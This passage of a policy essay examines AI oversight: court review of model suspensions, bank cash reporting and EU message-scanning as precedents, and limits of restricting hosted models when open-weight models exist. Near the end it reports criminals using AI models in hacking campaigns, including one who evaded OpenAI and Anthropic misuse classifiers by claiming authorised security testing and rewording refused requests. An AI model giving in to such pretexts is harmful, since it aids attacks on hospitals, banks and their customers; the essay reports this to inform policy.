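Anthropic's draft bill would let the government suspend a model only through a federal judge. Officials would have to state the danger, and the developer could answer with its own evidence. Before hundreds of millions of people lost access in the Fable case, the judge could have asked whether weaker models found the same flaws.

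The main objection is that a hearing takes time, and a model might help an attacker in the meantime. American judges can already issue a temporary restraining order in an emergency without first hearing the other side, and the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. The government could therefore have acted on the evening of 12 June and still have had to justify itself before the end of the month. Judges tend to defer to officials on national security, though, so the hearing might not be sceptical.

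A hearing between the government and a developer would still leave out the people who use the model. Legion had broken no rule and had no part in the dispute, but it lost a tool it had built its business on. It could go to court only because it could afford lawyers, and the government withdrew the order before any judge could help. A foreign hospital that used Fable 5 to check its software would have had even less chance of a remedy.

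Users need an appeal most when officials or providers judge them individually. If an authority refused the hospital tester a licence because it had confused her with someone else, she would need to know the reason, correct the mistake and have another person reconsider the decision. OpenAI offered no such appeal to people who failed its identity checks for security work. A legislature that created licences for users could require an appeal.

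But the authority could hear her appeal only if it had kept a record of her application, the evidence against her and its reasons. Deleting that file early would protect her privacy but destroy what she needed to prove the mistake. A legislature could let her choose, for example by requiring the authority to delete the file after 60 days unless she appealed. A licence for developers mostly avoids this conflict, because the files concern companies and their models.

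## Do monitoring duties stay within their limits?

American banks have reported their customers' large cash transactions to the government for more than fifty years, long enough to see whether a monitoring duty grows. The European Union, by contrast, has forbidden member states since 2000 to make internet companies monitor everyone. Its institutions have been arguing over the scanning of private messages since 2022.

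### What American banks report

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 to help investigators trace tax evaders and other criminals through their bank accounts. Under 1972 Treasury Department rules, a bank must file a currency transaction report whenever someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The report gives the person's name, address and taxpayer number. The bank must file it even if it suspects nothing, as when a restaurant owner deposits the takings from a busy weekend.

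A dealer can avoid the report by depositing $9,000 at a time. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime in 1986, and the next year the Treasury required banks to add up each person's transactions each day. Structuring is illegal even when the money was earned legally, so a woman who sells her car for cash and splits the deposit to avoid the report breaks the law. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove a defendant knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement the same year.

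In 1992 Congress authorised a second kind of report, the suspicious activity report. A cash report depends only on the amount of cash, but for this one bank employees have to judge whether a customer's behaviour is suspicious, and they may not tell the customer about the report. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act added customer identification, so banks now have to collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number from anyone who opens an account. Since 2018 they have also had to identify the owners of companies that open accounts.

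Some of this growth came from closing loopholes. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, describes how the adding-up rule affected record-keeping. A bank cannot know whether someone who deposits $3,000 in the morning will be back with $8,000 in the afternoon. One large bank therefore records depositors' details for deposits of $500 or more, and another bank's representative said that many banks record them for every cash transaction. Other large banks read the rule differently and record none below $10,000.

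The same audit found that some customers who dislike giving their details cancel the transaction or split it into smaller ones. If they split it, the bank may have to report them as suspicious, and that report can be more damaging than the one they were trying to avoid.

### What inflation did to $10,000

The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold, so inflation has extended the rule to transactions of lower real value. To match its 1972 value, the threshold would have had to be about $72,880 in 2023.

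Banks and other businesses filed 12.9 million cash reports in the 2002 financial year and 20.9 million in 2023. GAO calculates that a threshold linked to inflation would have cut the number by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Part of the increase came from software that has become better at spotting transactions that add up to more than $10,000. But inflation also extended the rule to millions of transactions that are smaller in real terms, without a vote in Congress or a decision by the Treasury. Egan and Heim foresaw a similar problem with their threshold for rented computing power, which more developers would cross each year if nobody raised it.

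Officials also widened the duty deliberately. Casinos and money-transfer shops, as well as banks, now have to file cash reports. The form has 57 fields, including one for gender that the Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN, added when it designed the electronic version. Filers complete the gender field on 77% of forms, though about 60% of the law enforcement agencies with access to the reports rarely or never use that field.

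In some places the reporting threshold is lower. PolicyRisk's *New Rules Proposed to Fight Money Laundering Better* summarises an order in force since March 2026 that makes certain money-transfer businesses near the Mexican border report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware* says an earlier order started at $200. Officials therefore sometimes relax these requirements, although in this case they raised the threshold to only a tenth of the national one.

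### Three attempts to reduce the reports

Congress has tried to reverse the growth by ordering the Treasury to cut the number of cash reports by at least 30%. In March 1994 Congress's auditor, the GAO, testified that businesses had filed nearly 50 million of these reports by April 1993 and that the total could double within three years (*Money Laundering*, 1994). The volume had made the reports difficult and expensive to analyse.

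The Treasury responded in 1997 and 1998 by letting banks exempt some business customers from cash reports, but banks made little use of this. By 2006 the number of reports had passed 15 million a year, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008). To exempt a petrol station that also sells lottery tickets and cars, for example, a bank has to establish that no more than half the station's revenue comes from activities on the Treasury's ineligible list, then check again every year. If the bank gets this wrong, it has broken the law. Filing another cash report is easier and safer. Businesses listed on the main stock exchanges qualify more readily, but there are only about 6,000 of them, while the cash reports for 2023 named nearly 11 million business customers.

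In the PATRIOT Act of 2001, which also added the identity checks, Congress complained that the volume of reports was "once again interfering with effective law enforcement", as the Cato Institute notes. A law passed at the end of 2020 required the Treasury to review the reporting threshold by January 2022. The Treasury had not published the review by July 2024, and officials blamed competing priorities. In July 2026 members of both parties pressed FinCEN's director to raise the threshold. She replied that senior officials might do so, though they had left the change out of a related rule proposal (Roland 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML*).

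Those who use the reports have little reason to want fewer of them, because banks and their customers bear most of the cost. In the 2024 audit, 76% of law enforcement agencies said a higher threshold would make it harder to fight crime, and 52% thought a lower one would help them. The American Bankers Association wants a threshold of at least $30,000.

### Checking the Cato Institute's figures

The Cato Institute says that in one year, compliance with the Act cost $59 billion, and the Act produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Cato uses these figures to argue against similar duties for AI companies.

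The number of reports is about right. The counts in FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) add up to 28.7 million for that year, and to between 27 and 28 million for each of the three years before. Of the 2025 reports, 1.8 million came from people declaring their own foreign accounts rather than from banks reporting on their customers. Three-quarters of the total were cash reports, and 4.8 million were reports of suspicious activity.

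The $59 billion is harder to confirm. Members of Congress repeated it in a June 2026 letter to FinCEN, according to the law firm Orrick (2026), but official data do not establish it. FinCEN's estimates imply that a cash report costs about $3.40 to file, while banks told the auditors it cost between $10 and $81. Even at $81 each, 21.5 million cash reports would cost $1.7 billion, or 3% of the total. The rest would have to come from investigating suspicious customers, checking identities, and paying for software and staff. It may well do so, but then $59 billion is the cost of the whole system and a poor measure of what the reports cost.

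The figure of 275 investigations is plausible but misleading. According to FinCEN, 11.7% of the criminal investigations that the IRS opened in the 2025 financial year began with one of these reports. If that was 275 cases, the IRS opened about 2,350 in all, which is believable. But suspicious activity reports led to nearly nine in ten of the cases that began with a report. Cash reports led to an average of only 35 IRS cases a year from 2020 to 2022, or about one for every half a million filed.

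However, the figure covers one agency and counts only cases that a report started. Investigators more often use the reports to find a suspect's other accounts or business partners once a case is open. The IRS searched them in 94% of its cases in 2025. That year, the FBI arrested 5,957 people it could link to a report, and 2,795 people with such links were convicted.

These links are weak evidence that the reports helped. In two-thirds of the IRS's new cases, the main suspect had been named in a cash report, but so have most people who run a busy restaurant or petrol station, probably, whether or not they cheat on their taxes. The IRS defends the current threshold partly by noting that nearly half of its investigations involved someone with a cash report under $20,000. Since about 65% of all cash reports are for $20,000 or less, this would be likely even if small reports were useless.

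The auditors' survey is more informative because it asked what investigators would have done without cash reports. An estimated 91% of agencies called these reports important, but 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% could have done so just as efficiently. In a separate report, GAO (2024) found that the government does not collect comprehensive data on financial crime across its agencies, so it is unknown whether the system as a whole reduces crime.

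In 2023, law enforcement agencies opened less than 3% of the cash reports filed over the previous decade. This is not necessarily a failure, because most entries in Mill's poison register would also have gone unread, and honest buyers would have preferred that. But Mill's shopkeeper kept the register in the shop, whereas banks send their reports to a government database run by FinCEN. Officials searched FinCEN's data nearly 64 million times in the 2025 financial year, without needing a judge's permission.

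### Why banks report too much

A bank that fails to report a criminal can face a large penalty. In the 2025 financial year, FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties on just three businesses, including TD Bank. But reporting an innocent customer carries almost no risk for the bank, because the law protects it from being sued over the report and the customer is unlikely to learn of it.

Suppose a suspicious activity report costs a bank $200 to prepare, and failing to report a real money launderer costs it $1 million on average. The bank saves money by reporting anyone whose chance of being a launderer is above one in 5,000. If it follows this rule, 4,999 out of 5,000 of the least suspicious customers it reports are innocent. Bankers call this defensive reporting, and it can happen without any banker being malicious or unusually nervous.

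The same incentive affects small details. The American Bankers Association complains that the forms are full of boxes investigators never read, yet these remain "compliance traps" for banks. The lawmakers who wrote to FinCEN said banks were spending their resources on "liability mitigation" when they should be identifying risk. The Cato Institute expects AI companies to flag every borderline customer if they face penalties for missing a dangerous one, and the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge may already have given OpenAI a reason to do so.

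Lawmakers can change this incentive without lowering their aims. If wrongly reporting a customer cost the bank another $1,000, for example in compensation, the bank would report only customers with at least a one in 830 chance of being launderers. A rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 takes a different approach. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, regulators would concentrate on significant or systemic failures, so a bank would risk less by failing to report one launderer. This could reduce defensive reporting if examiners follow the rule, but the billion-dollar penalties will probably keep banks cautious for some time.

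### What American judges allowed

In early decisions, judges removed most of the obstacles to the Bank Secrecy Act, even though the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government.

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's record-keeping and reporting rules. It reasoned that a bank's own records stayed with the bank until the government obtained them through legal process. It also found it reasonable to require banks to report cash transactions over $10,000, which it called abnormally large. The customers who sued did not claim to make such transactions, so the Court did not decide whether reporting them violated customers' rights. Justice Lewis Powell, who voted with the majority, warned that significantly extending the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions.

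The first case had treated customers as safe because the government needed legal process to see their records. Two years later, *United States v. Miller* (1976) weakened that protection by leaving customers unable to challenge the process. Federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery in Georgia had used subpoenas to get copies of Mitch Miller's cheques and deposit slips from two banks, which did not tell him. Miller argued that the subpoenas were defective, but the Court held that he had no constitutional right to object, because the papers were the banks' records and he had given the information to the banks voluntarily.

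Congress restored some protection in 1978 with a law that generally requires federal agencies to give customers notice and a chance to object before getting their bank records. The law does not apply to the reports that banks must file under the Bank Secrecy Act.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the reasoning in Miller's case. The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from his mobile phone company without a warrant. By five votes to four, the Court held that the government generally needs a warrant for such records. It reasoned that phones record their location without the owner doing anything and that few people can manage without one. The records also reveal where someone sleeps, worships and sees a doctor. But the Court called its decision narrow and left the rule on bank records in place.

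Prompts to an AI model resemble both kinds of record. Users deliberately send them to a company, as Miller did with his cheques. But a year of prompts may reveal more than a year of movements, because people tell the model why they are going to the doctor. The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and those acting for it, so it does not apply to an AI company that scans prompts on its own initiative. That could change if a statute required the scanning.

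### The European ban

European Union law forbids authorities from imposing a general obligation on internet intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. The rule dates from 2000 and is now in Article 8 of the Digital Services Act (2022). Intermediaries include internet access companies, social networks and other businesses that carry or store information for their users.

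The European Court of Justice interpreted the older rule in two cases brought by SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for composers. SABAM wanted a court to make Scarlet Extended, an internet provider, block customers from sharing SABAM members' music. The filter would have had to inspect all customers' traffic, at the company's expense and with no end date. In 2011 the judges ruled that national courts could not order such a filter. It would burden the company's business and process customers' personal data, and it might block lawful files because software could not always tell them from unlawful ones. In 2012 the judges rejected a similar filter for Netlog, a social network that stored its users' files.

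In 2019 the Court allowed a narrower kind of search. A Facebook user had insulted Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian politician, and an Austrian court found the post defamatory. The Court held that a national court could order Facebook to remove identical posts, whoever had written them. A national court could also order Facebook to remove posts with essentially the same message, provided the order was specific enough for Facebook to find them without judging for itself what was unlawful.

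To find these posts, software may have to search everyone's posts, which is still general monitoring in the ordinary sense. The Court treats the search as specific because a judge has already decided what the software must find. The filter SABAM wanted would have required the company to work out itself which files were unlawful, and the list of protected songs would have kept growing.

The ban has gaps. In December 2025 the Court held, in a case against the Romanian company Russmedia, that data-protection law requires an online marketplace to check advertisements for sensitive personal data before publishing them. The rules protecting intermediaries did not exempt the company from this duty. Article 8 is also ordinary legislation, so the EU can create exceptions by passing another law. Judges could strike down that law if it violated the rights to privacy and free expression in the EU's Charter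 of Fundamental Rights.

### Scanning private messages

European privacy rules normally forbid companies to examine private messages. In 2021 the EU made a temporary exception that let messaging services choose to scan for child sexual abuse material. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order companies to scan, even if the messages were end-to-end encrypted (readable only by the sender and recipient). According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, an order could last up to 24 months for abuse material and up to 12 months for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child to abuse them.

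The software would look for known abuse images, new abuse images and grooming, each of which takes more judgement to detect than the last. It can detect known images by comparing digital fingerprints. For new images, it has to estimate whether the person shown is a child and whether the picture shows abuse. For grooming, it has to interpret a conversation.

Supporters of scanning have a strong argument that police can't rely on complaints, because a young victim may be unable to tell anyone and there is often no suspect until somebody finds images of the abuse. In TechRadar's *Chat Control*, Hannah Swirsky of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images online, says it would be a mistake to search only individual suspects' messages, given the scale of the problem. The same article reports a letter from more than 600 scientists who say that nobody can currently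 build a reliable system to detect new images or grooming with an error rate below a few per cent. At 2%, a service that scanned a billion harmless messages a day would wrongly flag 20 million of them. The scientists also doubt the software that matches known images, while the Internet Watch Foundation considers it effective and respectful of privacy.

The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude encrypted messages from any scanning order. In October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council of member states' governments, dropped compulsory orders and proposed making the temporary permission permanent. In March 2026 Parliament rejected an extension by one vote, and the permission expired on 3 April.

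The permission to scan messages returned within four months. On 9 July most of the members voting wanted to reject a new version outright, but rejection at that stage required an absolute majority of 360. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* gives 314 votes for rejection, though Mondaq gives other totals. Parliament secured an exclusion for end-to-end encrypted messages, which also rules out scanning them on the user's phone before they are encrypted. The new permission runs until 3 April 2028. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan voluntarily, as the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*.

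Negotiators still disagreed about a permanent law at the beginning of December 2026. At least nine governments wanted to allow voluntary searches for all three kinds of content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Parliament insisted that searches be limited to particular users and known material, with a judge's approval. In late November Ireland, which had taken over the chair, proposed making the voluntary permission permanent and adding compulsory orders to search for both known and new images. These orders would target individual users or parts of a service. HeadTopics' *Chat scanning*, which summarises a report by the news site heise, adds that the governments would consider later whether to include grooming. The German Bar Association warned that Ireland's plan would also remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages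 that Parliament had won in July. The next talks were due on 8 December.

### Whether the ban protects people who use chatbots

Article 8 covers companies that carry or store information for other people. A chatbot provider stores its users' prompts and saved conversations, which looks like Netlog's hosting, but the model writes the answers itself. A court might therefore decide that the ban covers the saved prompts but not the answers, or that a chatbot is not an intermediary. If a chatbot is not an intermediary, Article 8 would not stop a member state from ordering providers to scan every conversation, though the rights the judges relied on in Scarlet's case would still apply.

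The ban does not cover voluntary scanning, because Article 8 limits only what authorities may impose. Under another article of the same law, intermediaries do not lose their protection from liability just because they look for illegal content in good faith. The misuse classifiers that AI companies already run would therefore be lawful under these provisions, even though they examine every user.

Messaging companies need special permission to scan messages only because separate rules protect confidential communications between people. A chatbot conversation involves only one person, so those rules probably don't apply, and the provider has to satisfy only general data-protection law. A teenager who tells a friend about her depression through a messaging service may therefore have stronger legal protection from scanning than one who tells a chatbot.

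The word "voluntary" can also mislead. A company may scan messages without an order because it expects a lawsuit or a harsher law if it does nothing, and its users have no more choice than they would if scanning were mandatory. Stefan von Raumer, the president of the German Bar Association, objects that companies' choice to carry out mass surveillance does not make it compatible with the rule of law.

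### Which limits held

The American cash-reporting requirement expanded without any action by officials because inflation lowered its real threshold every year. Indexing the threshold to inflation would have kept the requirement the same size without further debate. The European scanning permission had an expiry date, so it ended when legislators did not act. Supporters then needed a new law to restart the scanning, which gave opponents in the European Parliament real bargaining power, and the encryption exclusion was one of the concessions they won. An expiry date forces supporters to make their case again, but it cannot stop a determined majority from renewing a rule, and the European expiry date may soon disappear.

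Deletion rules also have to apply to anyone who receives the record. The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to keep their records for five years, but until June 2024 FinCEN's policy was to keep cash reports available to investigators indefinitely. The EU's 2021 permission let companies keep data about suspected abuse for up to 12 months. A similar limit on an AI provider's logs would have little effect if the provider had already sent copies to an agency with no limit of its own.

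Requiring a judge's approval can limit searches if the judge must approve each target. American wiretaps work this way, but officials can search cash reports as often as they like once their agency has access. The European scanning orders proposed in 2022 would also have required approval from a court or an independent authority, but a single order could have covered every user of a service for two years. Parliament's demand that orders name particular users is therefore at least as important as its demand for a judge.

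Monitoring is harder to limit to fixed content when the service is an AI. Software can search for a defamatory sentence or a known image because somebody has already identified it. But users can phrase a request to map a hospital's network in thousands of ways, and most such requests will be innocent. A law that required providers to find the malicious ones would require the independent judgement that the European Court did not let national courts demand of Facebook. Scanning for most AI misuse is therefore closer to detecting grooming than to matching a known image. However, a provider that must keep out one banned customer can look for that customer's name, payment card or device without monitoring anyone's conversations.

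## Can restrictions on hosted models work while open-weight models exist?

Refusals, passport checks and account bans on a hosted model won't stop a ransomware crew from using its own hardware to run an open-weight model that maps networks just as well.

A rule that covers only hosted models burdens the hospital tester, who obeys it, while the crew downloads an open-weight model instead. If the rule also covers downloads and personal computers, the authorities can enforce it only by finding out what people keep on their own machines, so the enforcement argument applies in full.

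The dilemma matters because open-weight models are only months behind hosted ones. If they were ten years behind, the crew would gain little by switching.

### How far behind open-weight models are

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. For each day, it counted back to the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score higher outright. In an earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, the average was three months.

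*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure, using a different index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a closed model had first reached its score 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model in November.

Open-weight models seem to be further behind at hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that one of the two, GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours,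 GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. In October, Barry reported a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The two studies used different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened.

The gap also varies by hacking task. British and American officials tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, on writing exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser, and it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, The Decoder reports. The difference was much smaller when the company Vals tested models on simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that an OpenAI model available only to vetted customers achieved about 81% of its objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%. Each attempt cost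 $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model, so a criminal who switches to DeepSeek may also save money.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train more heavily for the public ones. Developers of closed models also hold back some of their best models. A vetted partner with one of these models may therefore have a longer lead over the crew than Epoch AI estimates.

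### What four months are worth

Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January that can find a flaw in the records software used by 1,000 hospitals, and no open-weight model can find it until 1 May. Using the new model, the software's maker takes a month to find the flaw and publish a patch. Each month after that, half of the remaining hospitals install the patch. A ransomware crew with an equally good model breaks into 2% of the unpatched hospitals each month. The numbers are invented, but the value of a restriction depends on how far open-weight models lag behind, how quickly the flaw is patched and how often attackers break in.

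| Who can use the model from January to April | Break-ins by the end of the year |
|---|---|
| Everyone | About 60 |
| Only the software's maker | About 5 |
| Nobody | About 60 |

If only the maker has the model, the restriction lasts a third of the year but prevents more than nine-tenths of the break-ins, because only 125 hospitals are still unpatched in May. If the company keeps the model from everyone, the maker can't start work until May, and the hospitals suffer the same attacks four months later. If the maker has the model but never publishes a patch, the crew breaks into 20 hospitals a month from May onwards, or 160 instead of 240, so the restriction prevents only a third of the break-ins.

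Patches can also show attackers what was wrong with the software, which this example leaves out. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. If the crew could do the same when the hospital patch came out on 1 February, it would break into about 40 hospitals, and the restriction would prevent 20 break-ins instead of 55. Getting hospitals to install the patch within days would help more than extending the restriction.

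A study summarized by Mediafax gives some evidence of what defenders do with a head start. It compared 13 large American firms in Anthropic's Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese technology firms, which were not allowed to join. The Glasswing firms disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month, which would total nearly 1,900 over four months. But Anthropic chose the firms, and the gain falls to about 40% when they are compared with 26 large firms outside China. The study also counted only disclosed flaws, so it doesn't show how many customers installed the patches.

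The head start helps only defenders who are approved to use the restricted models. ORF Middle East points out that American companies limit their most capable hacking models to a few hundred approved organisations, and that nobody can predict who will be attacked next. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face defended itself with open-weight models. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that Hugging Face could not get access to a sufficiently capable frontier model.

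Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer. The hospital example supports Papadatos, since most of the harm there comes from slow patching. But it doesn't follow that Hugging Face would have been safer without the open-weight model.

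### The attacks on South Korean banks

Criminals sometimes act without waiting for the best model. Between late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several South Korean financial firms and stole customers' data. Shinhan Bank said the thief obtained the personal information of about 25,000 people. At least nine banks had disclosed attacks or been named as targets in the local press, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*. It is not certain that the same person attacked them all.

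CrowdStrike, an American security company, published its findings on 7 October. The attacker had mainly used ARTEX, a free Chinese program that directs AI models through the steps of a security test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that the attacker connected ARTEX to DeepSeek v4.1-flash, and also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. DeepSeek's model and GLM-5.3 are open-weight, while Grok 4.6 is a hosted model from Elon Musk's AI company. The attacker also asked Claude where people sold stolen Korean data.

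CrowdStrike traced the suspect through folders the attacker had carelessly left open to anyone. The first was at an internet address that CrowdStrike had linked to the attacks. A document in it led to a server in Hong Kong with more open folders, which contained histories of AI sessions. In one session, the user had asked for a CV as a security researcher and had given an age, an education and a home city in southern China.

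CrowdStrike thinks these details probably belong to the attacker, and it concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. But The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker's identity remains unconfirmed. A man who answered the phone at a number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter.

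Avis (2026) argues in *Papers at the Front Door* that an identity register for AI users would have done no better, because the suspect was not hiding behind an anonymous account. That is probably right about finding this suspect, but a verified name on a Grok or Claude account might have been better evidence than a CV, which anyone can invent. A provider could also have closed the account of someone who asked where to sell stolen data, but it would have had to examine the request.

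Neither measure would have stopped the attacker from using DeepSeek's model, which did most of the AI work. The published accounts don't specify whether the attacker ran it on private hardware or used a hosting service. A hosting service could have checked the attacker's identity, but anyone could have avoided the check by downloading the model. A more careful criminal would leave no open folders and avoid services that require a passport, so an identity check is least useful against the people who are hardest to trace in other ways.

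Criminals can also get around restrictions on hosted models without using open-weight ones. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model, telling the models he was doing authorised security tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, OpenAI's model flagged one breach of its rules and Anthropic's flagged nine, and the hacker could continue by rewording his requests. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own computer, and calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He argues that governments should instead prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk.

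Uren is right that hospitals and banks have to prepare for that world, and the argument is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience. But the hacker used models from late 2025, before Anthropic introduced the stricter classifiers on Fable 5. He and the Korean banks' attacker both used hosted models for at least part of their work. Some criminals evidently find hosted models convenient or better, and a restriction could slow them down even if it doesn't stop them.

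A strict rule may drive away lawful users as well. The Cato Institute expects researchers who know somebody is recording their questions to move to foreign or open-weight tools that no American company can see. If the tester leaves because of the identity checks and the crew leaves because of the classifiers, the provider learns less about both than it did before.

### Controlling training or release

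A four-month delay helps much less against a pathogen, because no software patch can stop one. Publishing the weights ends the delay permanently. AISI notes that the developer can then no longer monitor or withdraw the model, and that others can remove its safeguards. Before release, a government can act without monitoring any users.

Regulation could begin with the computers developers use to train models. Large clusters of chips use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. A 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report any cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 of the best chips available at the time. A powerful home graphics card performs roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, a millionth as many, so officials could enforce such a rule without learning anything about people's own computers.

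But a threshold that exempts small developers may also exempt capable open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. This is about one-seventeenth of the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. OpenAI's GPT-5 took perhaps 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 11 times as many, but scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 148 for Kimi K2.5. Both compute estimates are uncertain, especially the one for GPT-5. A threshold low enough to cover Kimi K2.5 would also cover many developers whose models are less capable.

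A government could instead require tests before a developer publishes a model's weights. Officials could allow most releases and block a model that gave real help with biological weapons.

A government can easily regulate only the developers in its own country. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about three months behind its Chinese rival. If the United States banned American companies from releasing weights, the crew would use the better Chinese model, so the ban would deny them little without China's cooperation. At present the United States does not even review its own developers' open releases. The Next Web reports that the government's voluntary framework apparently does not cover them.

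American limits on hosted models may increase demand for Chinese models, which would make cooperation harder to secure. RUSI argues that countries which could lose access to American models overnight have a reason to rely on open-weight models. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Blocking the release of open-weight models also reduces privacy. A man who runs a model on his own laptop can ask about his HIV medication without sending the question to a company. A hospital can use a model on patient records without the records leaving the building. For someone worried about monitoring, open-weight models are the main alternative to trusting a provider, and a rule that removed them would leave people with services that examine what they type.

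### Rules for people's own computers

If foreign weights remain available, a government that wants to keep people from getting them has to control downloads. It could order internet companies to block the sites that host them, but people could still share copies on portable drives. It could then ban possession, but the police would have to rely on tips and searches to enforce the ban. To find most offenders, the government would probably need software on every computer that reported which programs were running. It would then be inspecting the computers of millions of people who had harmed nobody, much as Bostrom's Panopticon would monitor their homes.

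The best open-weight models are too large for most home computers. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs 550 gigabytes of memory, while a top home graphics card has about 32. Many people who want to use such a model therefore have to rent computers or use a company that hosts it. A government could apply the same rules to these hosts as to other providers and leave private machines alone.

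This would extend the temporary advantage by some months. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on home graphics cards matched the performance of the best models within a year. But a company that rents out only chips normally has no prompts to examine, and the ransomware crew could rent from a foreign company that doesn't vet its customers.

American supporters of a "right to compute" want to limit government power to restrict private computing. Montana passed the first such law in 2025. Its Right to Compute Act allows the state and local governments to restrict people's private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, has since published a model version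 for other states.

The Montana law resembles Humboldt's demand that a restriction be indispensable, but a person can ask a judge to apply the law. A state order to install monitoring software on every computer would probably violate it, because less restrictive measures are available. A requirement to test the most dangerous models before release would be more likely to comply.

The law also lists some compelling interests: preventing fraud and deception, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, dealing with nuisances caused by data centres, and ensuring that operators of critical infrastructure under AI control have a plan for managing the risks. The list is not exhaustive, so the state could argue that preventing a biological attack is compelling too, and a judge would almost certainly agree. The dispute would then be about whether the particular restriction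 was necessary.

The protection has other gaps. It covers only lawful uses, so a legislature that banned a model might argue that running it was no longer lawful. If a judge agreed, the right would protect very little. Montana's legislators can also amend or repeal the act. The act does not bind Congress or federal agencies, so it could not have stopped Lutnick's order against Fable 5.

The act also does not limit what companies do. If the hospital tester lived in Montana, she could use the act to challenge a state rule on the model she ran at home, but OpenAI could still refuse her application for Daybreak and Anthropic could still scan her prompts.
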